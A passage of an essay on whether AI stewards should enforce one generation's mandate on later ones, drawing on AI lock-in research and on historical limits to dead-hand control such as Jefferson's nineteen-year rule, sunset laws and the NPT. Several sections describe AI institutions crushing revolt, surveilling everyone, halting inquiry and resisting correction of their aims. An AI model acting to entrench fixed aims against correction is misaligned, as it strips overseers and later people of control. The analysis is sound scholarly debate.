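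The AI could also ask the descendants for their opinions, and a founder who respected her family might want it to. This would improve its decisions, but the family would have a say only if they could overrule the AI. The founder's will could give them some real power by granting them a binding vote, although she would decide how much. If the AI listens to them because it calculates that she would have, it can stop as soon as that calculation changes.

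*The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019) questions why the dead should control wealth at all. It argues that the case for such control depends on limiting posthumous rights to wealth and excluding others, such as voting, and that this limit cannot be justified. AI makes the comparison less abstract. A model of the founder could fill in a ballot as easily as it chooses among her descendants, but hardly anyone would want the ballot counted, however accurate the model was. A defender could reply that she owned her money but not the election. That is a fair reason to let her decide who received her fortune in 2030, but a weaker reason to let a model of her keep judging people born a century after her death.

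## AI that enforces one generation's mandate on later ones

Courts and legislatures have authority over the shipping founder's AI, but an AI steward for a whole society might answer to nobody. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, claims that such an institution could pursue fixed aims for millions of years. To do so, it would have to store its aims without loss, keep its AI systems faithful to them and survive its opponents.

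### Storing the aims

Written instructions preserve very little of what their writers thought. We cannot find out how the Bible's writers would have judged a technology they never imagined, because they did not record enough of their views. An AI could record far more by spending years discussing difficult cases with the people writing its mandate, and people centuries later could ask it about new cases. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into software, later generations could question copies of the writers.

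Computer memory sometimes fails, but keeping several copies solves this cheaply. Suppose a steward keeps copies of its mandate in different cities, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day, and every night a program resets all of them to whatever the majority contain. The steward loses the text only if more than half the copies fail on the same day. With an odd number of copies *n*, the daily chance of this is about

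C(*n*, *m*) × 0.001^*m*

where *m* is (*n* + 1) ÷ 2, the smallest majority, and C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* copies out of *n*. With three copies, the steward could expect to lose the text after about 900 years. With five it would take about 270,000 years, and with nine about 22 billion, which is longer than the universe has existed.

This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a building destroys every copy inside it, so the copies have to be far apart. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe out all of them.

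### Keeping the AI faithful

An AI with a perfect copy of the mandate may still stop following it. A steward that manages the climate for a century has to learn a great deal, and that learning may change its aims, as it sometimes changes people's. Engineers may find a way to store an AI's aims separately from what it learns, but Finnveden and his co-authors do not rely on that.

The main proposed safeguard is to consult the original AI. When a difficult case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the AI as it was on its first day, tell it only the facts it needed and ask for a ruling. The way the facts were presented might sway the answer, so the institution could start many copies, brief them differently and let them argue. It could also periodically reset AI systems doing routine work to a tested state, and have copies that had spent less time on the job supervise them. The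 philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting the original to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Sometimes the fresh copies might keep disagreeing, or reject a conclusion that better-informed copies accepted. A cautious institution could choose a safe, second-best option and keep the troublesome argument away from its AI systems in future. If it feared change enough, it could halt progress in philosophy or even in technology. Its aims could then last even if they were incoherent, because it would prevent anyone from discovering the incoherence.

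### The usual causes of change

Every past regime has either fallen or changed a great deal, but Finnveden and his co-authors argue that the causes of these changes may disappear. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. New technologies have favoured new values, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. An institution already far ahead of everyone else, with as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, would have much less to fear from new inventions.

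Revolts often succeed because soldiers join them or refuse to stop them. AI soldiers that shared the institution's aims would do neither. The institution could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade, so after ten years the cost would be between $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that an institution would need this much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space.

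The remaining cause is death, which MacAskill calls "a natural brake" on entrenched values because new generations replace the people who held them. An AI does not age, and MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Even without such copies, people may one day be able to choose the preferences of their AI successors and perhaps of their children. Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it could stop that progress.

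It is unclear how much past change was due to death. The economist Bryan Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated, in work that was unpublished when Finnveden and his co-authors cited it, that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since most dictators may lose power before they die, while ideologies may change mainly when leaders are replaced. If so, an ageless ruler would still face rivals, and an AI steward could outlast the values of the people who wrote its mandate only if it had also dealt with revolt and foreign pressure.

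### What lock-in means, and how likely it is to be possible

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, treating things such as the weather as random.

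They chose this over a definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote of features that are "almost impossible to change". Ord's definition requires deciding who is able to make the change. Suppose a steward could lift the ban on heritable gene changes tomorrow but, because of how its makers built it, never will. The ban will clearly stay in place, but it is hard to say whether changing it is possible.

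The paper that proposes the uncertainty definition acknowledges that a society could count as locked in even if it argues about the gene ban in every generation and keeps it each time. The definition could therefore treat that society the same as one whose steward blocks the argument, although only the second is under dead-hand control.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and about defence against opponents solid. They are less certain that anyone can build an AI with the intended aims and keep those aims from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not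 that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20 per cent as fairly well supported. All of this assumes that the institution starts with unrivalled economic and military power. MacAskill thinks a single country could do much the same within its own borders, or that two countries could bind each other by treaty.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives a reason to be more doubtful. It considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would never help it trample on others. Since AI systems help to design their successors, each one would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Steering AI reliably across many generations would presumably be harder than steering it once. If each handover from one system to the next had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the mandate and nothing caught the error, the mandate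 would have an 86 per cent chance of surviving 150 yearly handovers and almost no chance of surviving a million. To have an even chance of surviving a million, the risk of losing it at each handover could be no more than about 1 in 1.4 million.

That is a serious objection to the claim about millions of years, but it matters little to the people of 2180. Dead-hand control needs to last only about a century to bind people who had no part in writing its terms.

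### The dead-hand argument for AI

The case for limiting a steward's mandate, on the model of the case for limiting a will, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The people who write the mandate will not be the people it binds.
2. The writers cannot foresee what those people will need.
3. Those people cannot easily undo the mandate.
4. The mandate therefore needs a limit in time.

The first premise becomes true only as the writers die, which would take until about 2092 for a mandate from 2030. If medicine stopped people ageing and dying after 2030 and the number of births stayed the same, the writers would still be 27 per cent of the population in 2180. Immortal writers may be a worse problem than dead ones because, although they can change their minds, they can also use their power to protect their position.

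The first premise is also true of most laws. A statute against murder doesn't need to lapse when the legislators who passed it die, because their successors can repeal it by an ordinary vote. The first premise matters only when the third is also true.

Like the shipping founder's AI, a steward would know the facts of 2180 but judge them by old values, so the worry behind the second premise is mainly about values. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that by 2050, governance systems with the values of 2026 will be working against what people have come to want. Nobody can check that yet, but history offers some support. In 1880, 150 years before the imagined mandate, no country let women vote in national elections, and a steward appointed then to protect the electoral system might have protected that exclusion.

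Some needs are much easier to foresee. People in 2180 will almost certainly want protection from engineered plagues, for example. The mandate's writers could also make the second premise false by designing later generations to want whatever the mandate provides. MacAskill thinks people would probably sincerely support the regime of a dictator who could do this. The steward would then meet later generations' needs perfectly, and the objection would be that someone else had chosen those needs.

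Whether the third premise is true depends on how the writers design the steward. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution too strong for any rebellion could still let people change its course by voting. They think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The third premise would be true of a steward that allowed no such changes, or allowed them only on paper. The writers may not even need to choose a permanent mandate at the start. MacAskill describes how a government could use ten secure years to secure the next twenty, then forty, until its hold became permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

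If the third premise is false, the conclusion does not follow, because people who can end a mandate whenever they choose do not need it to expire by itself. If the premise is true, a time limit helps only if the steward stops when the limit is reached, and it does nothing for people who live before then. Franklin's loans, for example, stopped working a century before his trust expired. The premises establish that later generations need some reliable way out of the mandate, but not that it has to be a fixed end date.

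### Fixed aims and flawed reasoning

A mandate with the right aims could still go wrong. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, gave an example in an October 2022 comment on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in*. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new arrangement of matter will produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw shared by AI systems throughout the civilisation, and the new arrangement produces something else. The civilisation keeps its aim but stops achieving it, without anyone noticing.

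Dai added that locking in one design for producing pleasure would not be a safe solution, because the design might be flawed and a bad argument could still persuade the AI systems to pursue it in a disastrous way.

Consulting an unchanged copy of the AI would not correct a flaw in the original, because the copy would have the same flaw. A majority vote among several copies would correct only errors that differ from one copy to another. If nine copies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong about once in 1,100 cases. If they all misjudged the same cases, the majority would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy.

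Finnveden broadly agreed. He replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument, but that if it kept thinking about its values, whether its thinking was correct would remain an open question. Review by people would help only if they could follow the argument without relying on the AI to explain it. Dai had already argued, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. We could solve them all beforehand and program in the answers, or learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematics and program that in, but we don't seem close to doing either.

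His worry strengthens the case for a way out, even from a mandate whose aims everyone still shares. But the problem he describes also makes a way out harder to use, because people will not vote to replace a steward they believe is doing what they want. An end date would help only if they used it to look for mistakes.

### Protections that should perhaps never lapse

Some terms of a mandate look better without a time limit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to enshrine basic human rights for a very long time. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. They also mention weapons so powerful that a single use could cause civilisation to collapse.

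A ban on such a weapon is poorly suited to periodic expiry. Suppose the ban ends every 30 years unless people renew it, and each renewal has a 2 per cent chance of failing because of deadlock, war or carelessness. The chance of at least one failure in five renewals is nearly 10 per cent. A trust that lapses by accident can pay out its money with little harm done, but people might not get the chance to restore a ban on a civilisation-ending weapon.

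Permanent rules that protect rights seem much safer when they restrict the steward than when they restrict people. A rule that the steward must never stop people from voting leaves later generations freer. The ban on heritable gene changes restricts those generations, even if its writers meant it to protect a child's right to an unaltered genome. The distinction is imperfect, since a permanent ban on surveillance by the steward could prevent a later generation from tracking down someone with a dangerous weapon.

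A permanent list of rights also does not have to be complete. A list from 1880 would probably have left out votes for women, but the omission would have done little lasting harm if later generations could add to the list. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a similar split for the written principles that developers train an AI to follow. Commitments to human rights and democratic values would be "relatively fixed", and people would revise the more practical provisions over time. Since even the basic commitments would be only relatively fixed, somebody would still have to decide when they need to change.

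### Agreements that are possible only early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements become impossible if people wait until they know more, as writers of a mandate are often advised to do. For example, two neighbours can agree to share the cost if lightning strikes either house, but only before it strikes.

Forethought's main example concerns the United States and China before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Each side controls 10 units of resources. Each thinks it has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give it 10,000 units and leave the other with 1. Assume that each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a certain

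√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units

and both sides should much prefer to split the total and take 5,000 each.

The chance to agree shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. A side with probability *p* of winning values the gamble at 10,000^*p* units. At 90 per cent that is about 4,000 units, so the side would still accept an even split, but above about 92 per cent it would rather gamble. Both sides would still prefer some unequal split to the gamble, but the weaker side would get much less.

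This conflicts with a time limit. If the agreement expired after 20 years, the side that had pulled ahead could demand better terms, and both might race to be ahead by then. Even so, Forethought sees advantages in agreeing in stages, because neither side knows how its values will change. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and that may have made the treaty possible.

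A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the shorter version of a longer paper, objected that powerful countries often break agreements with weaker ones. The longer paper suggests that AI might prevent this, because two countries could jointly build an armed force controlled by AI systems that would enforce the terms against either of them. If that worked, it would also make the third premise of the dead-hand argument true. The agreement has value because nobody can leave it when it becomes inconvenient, including people born long after it was made who have better reasons than greed for wanting to leave.

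Forethought's general argument for such agreements is that they improve the prospects of everyone who makes them and hurt nobody else. But they could hurt later generations, who are not parties to them. The argument probably extends to later generations when an agreement only splits resources, because a child born in either country in 2100 would also be better off with a guaranteed share than with an even chance of almost nothing. It does not extend to terms about how to use the resources. Forethought suggests that early deals might cover only who owns what. Hirsch and Wang similarly worried more about trusts fixing how property is used than about who could benefit.

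The other main danger is that people agree before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost immediately for very little. Forethought would consider testing whether people understand a deal, limiting how much of their future resources they can commit (to 10 per cent, for example), and letting a later AI cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it. These safeguards would work better for private bargains than for a treaty between great powers, since no higher authority could impose them on the two governments.

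### Three mandates

The dead-hand argument applies very differently depending on what a steward has to do. The table shows how the five reasons for limiting the wishes of the dead apply to three possible mandates.

| Reason for a limit | Keep our constitution as written | Prevent one weapon | Do what the living decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers cannot foresee the future | Strong | Weak, except for what counts as the weapon | Applies only to the voting rules |
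| Each generation should have its turn | Strong | Weak | Met, if no generation can end the arrangement |
| Resources should move to better uses | Applies where the text fixes their use | Applies if the technology has peaceful uses | Mostly met |
| Too much power in one place | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| The dead have no standing | Strong | Weak, since the living have their own reasons for the ban | Applies only to the voting rules |

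A steward that kept a constitution exactly as written would be the clearest case of dead-hand control, and all five reasons count against it to some degree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could help a world government's written constitution last for an extremely long time, since the government would face no pressure from rival states.

Even the meaning of "as written" is unclear. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that any rule or principle meant to guide future behaviour is unavoidably vague, and notes how much people have written about the four-page American constitution. Asking its writers would not settle every dispute. In 1791 Madison rejected Hamilton's view that the constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank. In 1816, as president, he signed a law creating one, having come to accept that years of practice had settled the question. A fresh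 copy of the Madison of 1791 might have concluded that the Madison of 1816 had drifted, when he may instead have learned something. Most of the objections become weaker if the constitution the steward enforces includes a workable amendment procedure and the steward obeys that too.

The argument is weakest against a mandate to prevent one weapon. Its writers can foresee that later generations will want to stay alive, and using the weapon even once might deprive every later generation of the chance to make its own choices. Finnveden and his co-authors add that such a steward would not have to judge every borderline case as its makers would, provided it stopped the flagrant ones and interfered with very few normal activities. This would be harder in biology, because research that could produce a plague can also produce a vaccine.

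The objection to concentrated power remains. To prevent a small group from secretly building the weapon, the steward might need to watch laboratories everywhere and be strong enough to raid any of them. That power would be dangerous from the first year, whatever the mandate's end date. Changing the steward's aims would also be risky, but *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that people generally regard the ability to modify an AI's goals as necessary for reducing accidents, and that guaranteeing a principle across generations of AI would probably mean suppressing that ability. Enforcing a ban that deserves to be permanent could therefore require a steward that nobody can correct.

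An AI steward that does whatever living people decide may not be a form of dead-hand control. The people who wrote its mandate would have fixed how later generations make decisions, but not what they decide. If most people in 2180 wanted doctors to remove an inherited disease, the steward would let them.

Even this mandate needs at least one permanent term, a rule that no generation may take power from later ones. Suppose 60 per cent of voters in 2080 tell the steward to follow their wishes forever and ignore anyone born later. Obeying would leave the people of 2180 under dead-hand control, while refusing would enforce a rule from 2030 against a majority of living voters. Refusing seems right, because the old rule limits the voters of 2080 only to stop them from taking power from everyone after them.

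The writers would also have to define who counts as living. MacAskill expects most of the beings people create in the future to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. If those systems could vote, whoever made the most of them could win every election without breaking any rule. If they could not vote, and some of them turned out to have interests that matter, the writers of 2030 would have excluded them permanently.

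A further question is whether the steward should follow what people want now or what they would want after careful thought. Dai has said that finding the right way to deliberate about values seems to require a philosophical breakthrough, with a solution convincing enough that everyone accepts it. Until then, a steward that followed what people would want after reflection would be relying on its own prediction. If the people of 2180 voted to allow the treatment, it could tell them that on reflection they would have voted against it.

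## Constitutions, treaties and mandates with an end date

No government has yet had to set a term for an AI steward, but people have argued since the 1780s about whether one generation's decisions should expire before they bind the next. Several attempts to set end dates for public powers have run long enough to have results.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

The best-known argument for making every law expire is in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, which Jefferson wrote in Paris on 6 September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and live off its produce during their lifetimes. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several later generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the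 same was true of a nation.

Jefferson wanted to find out how long a nation could bind itself. He first imagined a society in which everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies at 55, because the mortality tables of his time gave people who reached 21 an average of 34 more years. Such a generation could borrow for 34 years when it came of age, 33 years at 22, and only one year at 54. In a real society people are born and die every day, so he looked instead for the date by which most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead.

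Jefferson used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that recorded the ages at which 23,994 people had died. If that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table, the society would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years.

In a population of constant size, the adults who are still alive after *t* years are exactly as numerous as the people who are now older than 21 + *t*. If *N*(*a*) is the number of people older than *a*, Jefferson's term therefore satisfies

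*N*(21 + *t*) = ½ × *N*(21)

The term is the median adult age minus 21, so Buffon's table implies a median adult age of 39 years and 8 months. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 2030 mandate, that everyone lives to 80 and votes from 18, the same method gives a term of 31 years.

Jefferson concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right". He wanted the French constitution to apply this limit to public debt, partly because governments that could borrow less would fight fewer wars. The principle would also let a legislature change the use of land given long ago to churches, hospitals and colleges, as Mill and Hobhouse later wanted for English endowments.

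Jefferson asked when half of all the adults would be dead, which is the right date for a law to expire only if they all supported it. On the modern assumptions, if 60 per cent of adults approved a law, its surviving supporters would fall below half of the electorate after about ten years. Someone who comes of age the day after the vote also has to live under the result for the full term without having voted on it.

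Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws does not remove the need for them to expire. Repeal would be equivalent to expiry only if the majority could always get its way without obstruction. In practice, he wrote, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests get in the way, so a law with a time limit is much easier to manage than one that somebody has to repeal.

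### Madison's reply

Madison got the letter several months later and answered on 4 February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he called the idea a great one but doubted that it suited human affairs. He divided the acts of a society into constitutions, laws that make binding promises (such as public debts), and ordinary laws.

He thought that a constitution that came up for revision so often would lose the respect people give to old institutions. Each revision might create new factions, and if the people failed to act in time, there might be no government.

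Madison disagreed with Jefferson's premise about debts. He argued that the earth in its natural state may belong to the living, but the dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A nation may borrow to repel an invader whose conquest would have harmed its descendants for generations, and 19 years may be too short to repay the loan. He proposed instead that the burdens passed to the living should not exceed the benefits passed to them, though he admitted that few national debts would meet this test.

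Madison's objection to letting ordinary laws expire every 19 years was practical. Most property rights depend on such laws, so at each expiry people who wanted to revive the old rights would fight with people who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would work less if they could not count on keeping what they earned.

Madison also turned Jefferson's point about obstruction against him, arguing that the obstacles to repealing a bad law also make it hard to renew a good one. Suppose a law must pass a lower house, a senate and a governor, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep it. If the law lapses unless all three renew it, it survives 51 per cent of the time. If it continues unless all three agree to repeal it, it survives more than 99 per cent of the time. Neither figure matches the 80 per cent support, so the choice between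 expiry and repeal depends on whether it would be worse to lose a good law or to keep a bad one.

Madison's solution was tacit assent, the idea that people consent to established laws unless they object to them. He thought society could not do without it, because majority rule is itself an agreement, and everyone coming of age would have to be asked to accept it if silence did not count as consent. This is persuasive about majority rule, but silence is good evidence of consent only when people can object with some chance of success. Madison conceded that tacit assent could be dangerous and relied on well-designed governments to limit the danger. He would still have been glad to see Congress adopt Jefferson's principle to curb unjust burdens on later generations, but he had little hope of that, and the federal Constitution has no end date.

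### The states that have to ask

Some state constitutions adopted a milder version of Jefferson's idea. They stay in force, but at fixed intervals the state must ask voters whether to call a convention to revise them. Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* lists 14 such states. Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island ask every ten years, Michigan every 16, and Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma every 20. Snider's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums* (2026) traces the 20-year interval to Jefferson's theory and puts the combined population of the 14 states at 88 million, about a quarter of the country.

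If voters say yes, they elect delegates and then vote on whatever the convention proposes. If they say no, the existing constitution stays in force. In the terms used for an AI steward's mandate, this is review rather than renewal.

New Hampshire's 1784 constitution ordered a convention after seven years. In 1792 the state became the first to require regular votes on whether to hold a convention, with one every seven years. *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions in the Nineteenth and Twentieth Centuries* (Dinan, 2022) counts about 250 state conventions since the 1770s. Only 25 of them were called because a constitution required the state to ask voters whether to hold one. Most of those were in New Hampshire, where until 1964 a convention was the only way to change the constitution.

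Voters last approved a state constitutional convention in 1984, in Rhode Island, which held it two years later. New Hampshire voters had approved one in 1972 and another in 1982, and Hawaii voters approved one in 1976. *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, from concon.info, lists 36 further votes from 1986 to 2022. Rhode Island voted again in 2024 and Michigan in 2026, and none of these 38 votes led to a convention.

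In two of the 38, more people voted yes than no. Hawaii's voters favoured a convention in 1996 by 163,869 to 160,153, and Maryland's did in 2010 with 54 per cent. In both states the legislature argued that the proposal needed a majority of everyone who voted in that election, so skipping the question in effect counted as a no vote.

Legislatures have also obstructed the process more directly. Iowa's voters called a convention in 1920 with almost 56 per cent in favour, as Ballotpedia's *Iowa Constitutional Convention, Question 1 (1920)* records. It never met, because the two houses said they could not agree on the terms and passed no law to organise it. Oklahoma last put the question to voters in 1970. The legislature refused to hold the next vote, due in 1990, and in 1994 asked voters to abolish the requirement. Voters declined, and concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative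 Information* shows that no bill to hold the overdue vote has passed.

Michigan's vote on 3 November 2026 was more typical. In an early count, about 76 per cent of votes were against a convention, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026), and the Associated Press called the result that night. Voters had also rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010. CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026) puts the expected cost at about $10.2 million, roughly a dollar per resident, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the result. Voters will be asked again in 2042.

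Snider, who wants to strengthen these referendums, blames legislators and the interest groups that are good at influencing them, since both would lose power to a convention. In Alaska in 2022, the "no" campaign outspent the "yes" campaign almost 80 to 1, and 70 per cent of voters said no. But Michigan's voters have been refusing since 1978, and a simpler reason to say no is that every state can now amend its constitution one clause at a time. The Associated Press' *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention* reported that opponents there made this argument. Dinan says voters also worry that a convention would open a "Pandora's box" of changes nobody asked for.

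So the 38 refusals do not show that the votes are useless. They are better evidence of consent than the silence Madison relied on, because voters were asked. They give less reason to think a state could use the procedure against a legislature determined to resist it, because the legislature has to help organise the convention that might reduce its power.

### Sunset laws

A sunset law is closer to what Jefferson wanted. It ends an agency, a licensing board or a statute on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it, usually after officials have reviewed its work. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976, with encouragement from Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government. Thirty-five states had such laws by 1982.

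Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, most of them between 2005 and 2014. Legislators let 104 boards or laws end (21 per cent). Ohio distorts the total, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees and ended 79 of 274. In the other ten states, only 25 of 231 ended (about 11 per cent). Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none of the 48 they reviewed.

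Renewal was therefore the normal outcome, but not always a formality. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 review reports, a sample they call suggestive and not scientific. Seven led to renewal with significant changes, five to renewal with none, two to abolition and one to a postponed decision. Maryland decided to keep regulating electrolysis, the removal of hair with an electric current, but judged that the profession had become too small to support its own board. It closed the board and gave the work to a committee under the Board of Nursing.

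Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, surveyed all 35 states for Common Cause and found that an average sunset review cost nearly $12,000 and the median one took 500 hours of staff time. Half of the states complained that reviews took too long. In most states the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the respondents said they heard only from members of the licensed profession. The respondents, mostly officials responsible for the reviews, thought pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the reviewers' advice. A barber has a much stronger reason than his customers to attend a hearing about the barbers' board.

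The evidence is mixed on whether sunset reviews save money. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study which estimated that Texas saved $783.7 million over 27 years from reviews that cost $28.6 million, or $27 for every dollar spent. They also cite Jonathan Waller's doctoral thesis, which found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Both findings could be right if wasteful states were more likely to pass these laws. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports that one of the institute's researchers found economic gains in data from 1963 to 2022, though the gains depended heavily on how a state designed its law. The institute is an advocacy group, so its summary needs independent support.

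Some legislatures have abandoned or weakened the deadline. North Carolina dropped automatic termination in 1981, and by 2010 five states had repealed their sunset laws. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* lists one state that kept its reviews but since 1992 has had to pass a bill to close an agency, so agencies there now continue by default. Colorado has kept automatic termination. It may renew an agency for at most 15 years, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*, and in 2026 its legislators had to consider 16 state functions that would end on 1 September without a new bill.

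Congress has used the device less often, but it did attach an end date to some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. Sixteen provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005. In 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new date. It kept extending those two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate failed to agree on terms. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier. The end date eventually stopped two powers that Congress might never have voted to repeal, but only almost two decades after the emergency that produced them.

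### A treaty with one date for deciding

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970, is a rare example of an arms agreement that required its parties to decide later how long it would last. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted a treaty with no end. West Germany, Italy and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently while their neighbours kept them. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

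The text did not include an option for the conference to end the treaty outright. It also did not specify what would happen if the conference failed to choose, and lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty would continue or lapse.

The conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April 1995. Several non-aligned countries wanted a series of 25-year terms, so that the nuclear powers would have to account for their progress on disarmament before each renewal. Canada collected signatures for indefinite extension from more than 100 of the 178 parties, and only 90 were needed. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear countries got a stronger review every five years, a resolution on the Middle East, and a set of principles that included finishing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished the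 test ban on time, but it has never come into force.

When its members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons traded a deadline, which gave them some power over the nuclear states, for promises they could not enforce. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed in the same way while the deadline was still ahead, so its removal does not by itself explain the later failures.

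In 1995, governments used their one scheduled decision on how long the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should last to extend it indefinitely, which left later generations without a scheduled decision of their own. This is less troubling than it would be in most agreements, because a ban on spreading nuclear weapons is among the rules people are least likely to regret, and because any country can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. That right to leave keeps the treaty from being a form of dead-hand control, but it is also the treaty's largest weakness. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

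### The sacred trust in South West Africa

After the First World War, the victors borrowed the language of trusts for the territories they had taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant described the well-being and development of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilisation". Certain states would govern the territories under mandates, much as trustees, and report to the League every year. The inhabitants were the beneficiaries, but hardly anyone consulted them.

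The League of Nations mandates had no end dates. The former Ottoman territories were to receive advice until they could "stand alone", and Iraq became independent in 1932. South West Africa, a former German colony, went to South Africa in 1920 under a class of mandate that let South Africa govern it as part of its own territory.

The League dissolved in 1946. Most of the remaining mandates passed to the new trusteeship system of the United Nations, but South Africa asked to annex South West Africa instead. After officials consulted the chiefs, it said that most of the African population had agreed. The General Assembly refused because people without political rights could not give a meaningful answer. South Africa then claimed that the mandate had ended with the League, and that this freed it from supervision but did not oblige it to leave.

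In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's mandate over South West Africa was still in force and that the United Nations had inherited the League of Nations' supervisory role. South Africa did not accept this, and in 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued it. In July 1966, after almost six years, the judges split seven to seven and the president used his casting vote to dismiss the case. The court held that neither country had a legal right of its own at stake. The same problem of standing protects a badly run charity when no particular person has the right to complain.

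That October the General Assembly voted 114 to 2 to end the mandate, but South Africa stayed in the territory. In June 1971 the Court advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it had to withdraw. South Africa had argued that the mandate did not provide for revocation. The judges replied that a party can generally end an agreement after a serious breach, and that the lack of a revocation clause did not remove this right. They also held that concepts such as the sacred trust were bound to evolve, so they interpreted the 1919 text in light of the later law of self-determination.

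None of this made South Africa withdraw its army. An advisory opinion is not binding, and when other countries proposed sanctions over the territory in 1981, the United States, Britain and France vetoed them in the Security Council. The liberation movement SWAPO had been fighting since 1966. South Africa agreed to leave in December 1988, in a deal that also required Cuba to withdraw its troops from neighbouring Angola. The people of the territory voted in November 1989, and it became independent as Namibia on 21 March 1990, more than 23 years after the United Nations ended the mandate.

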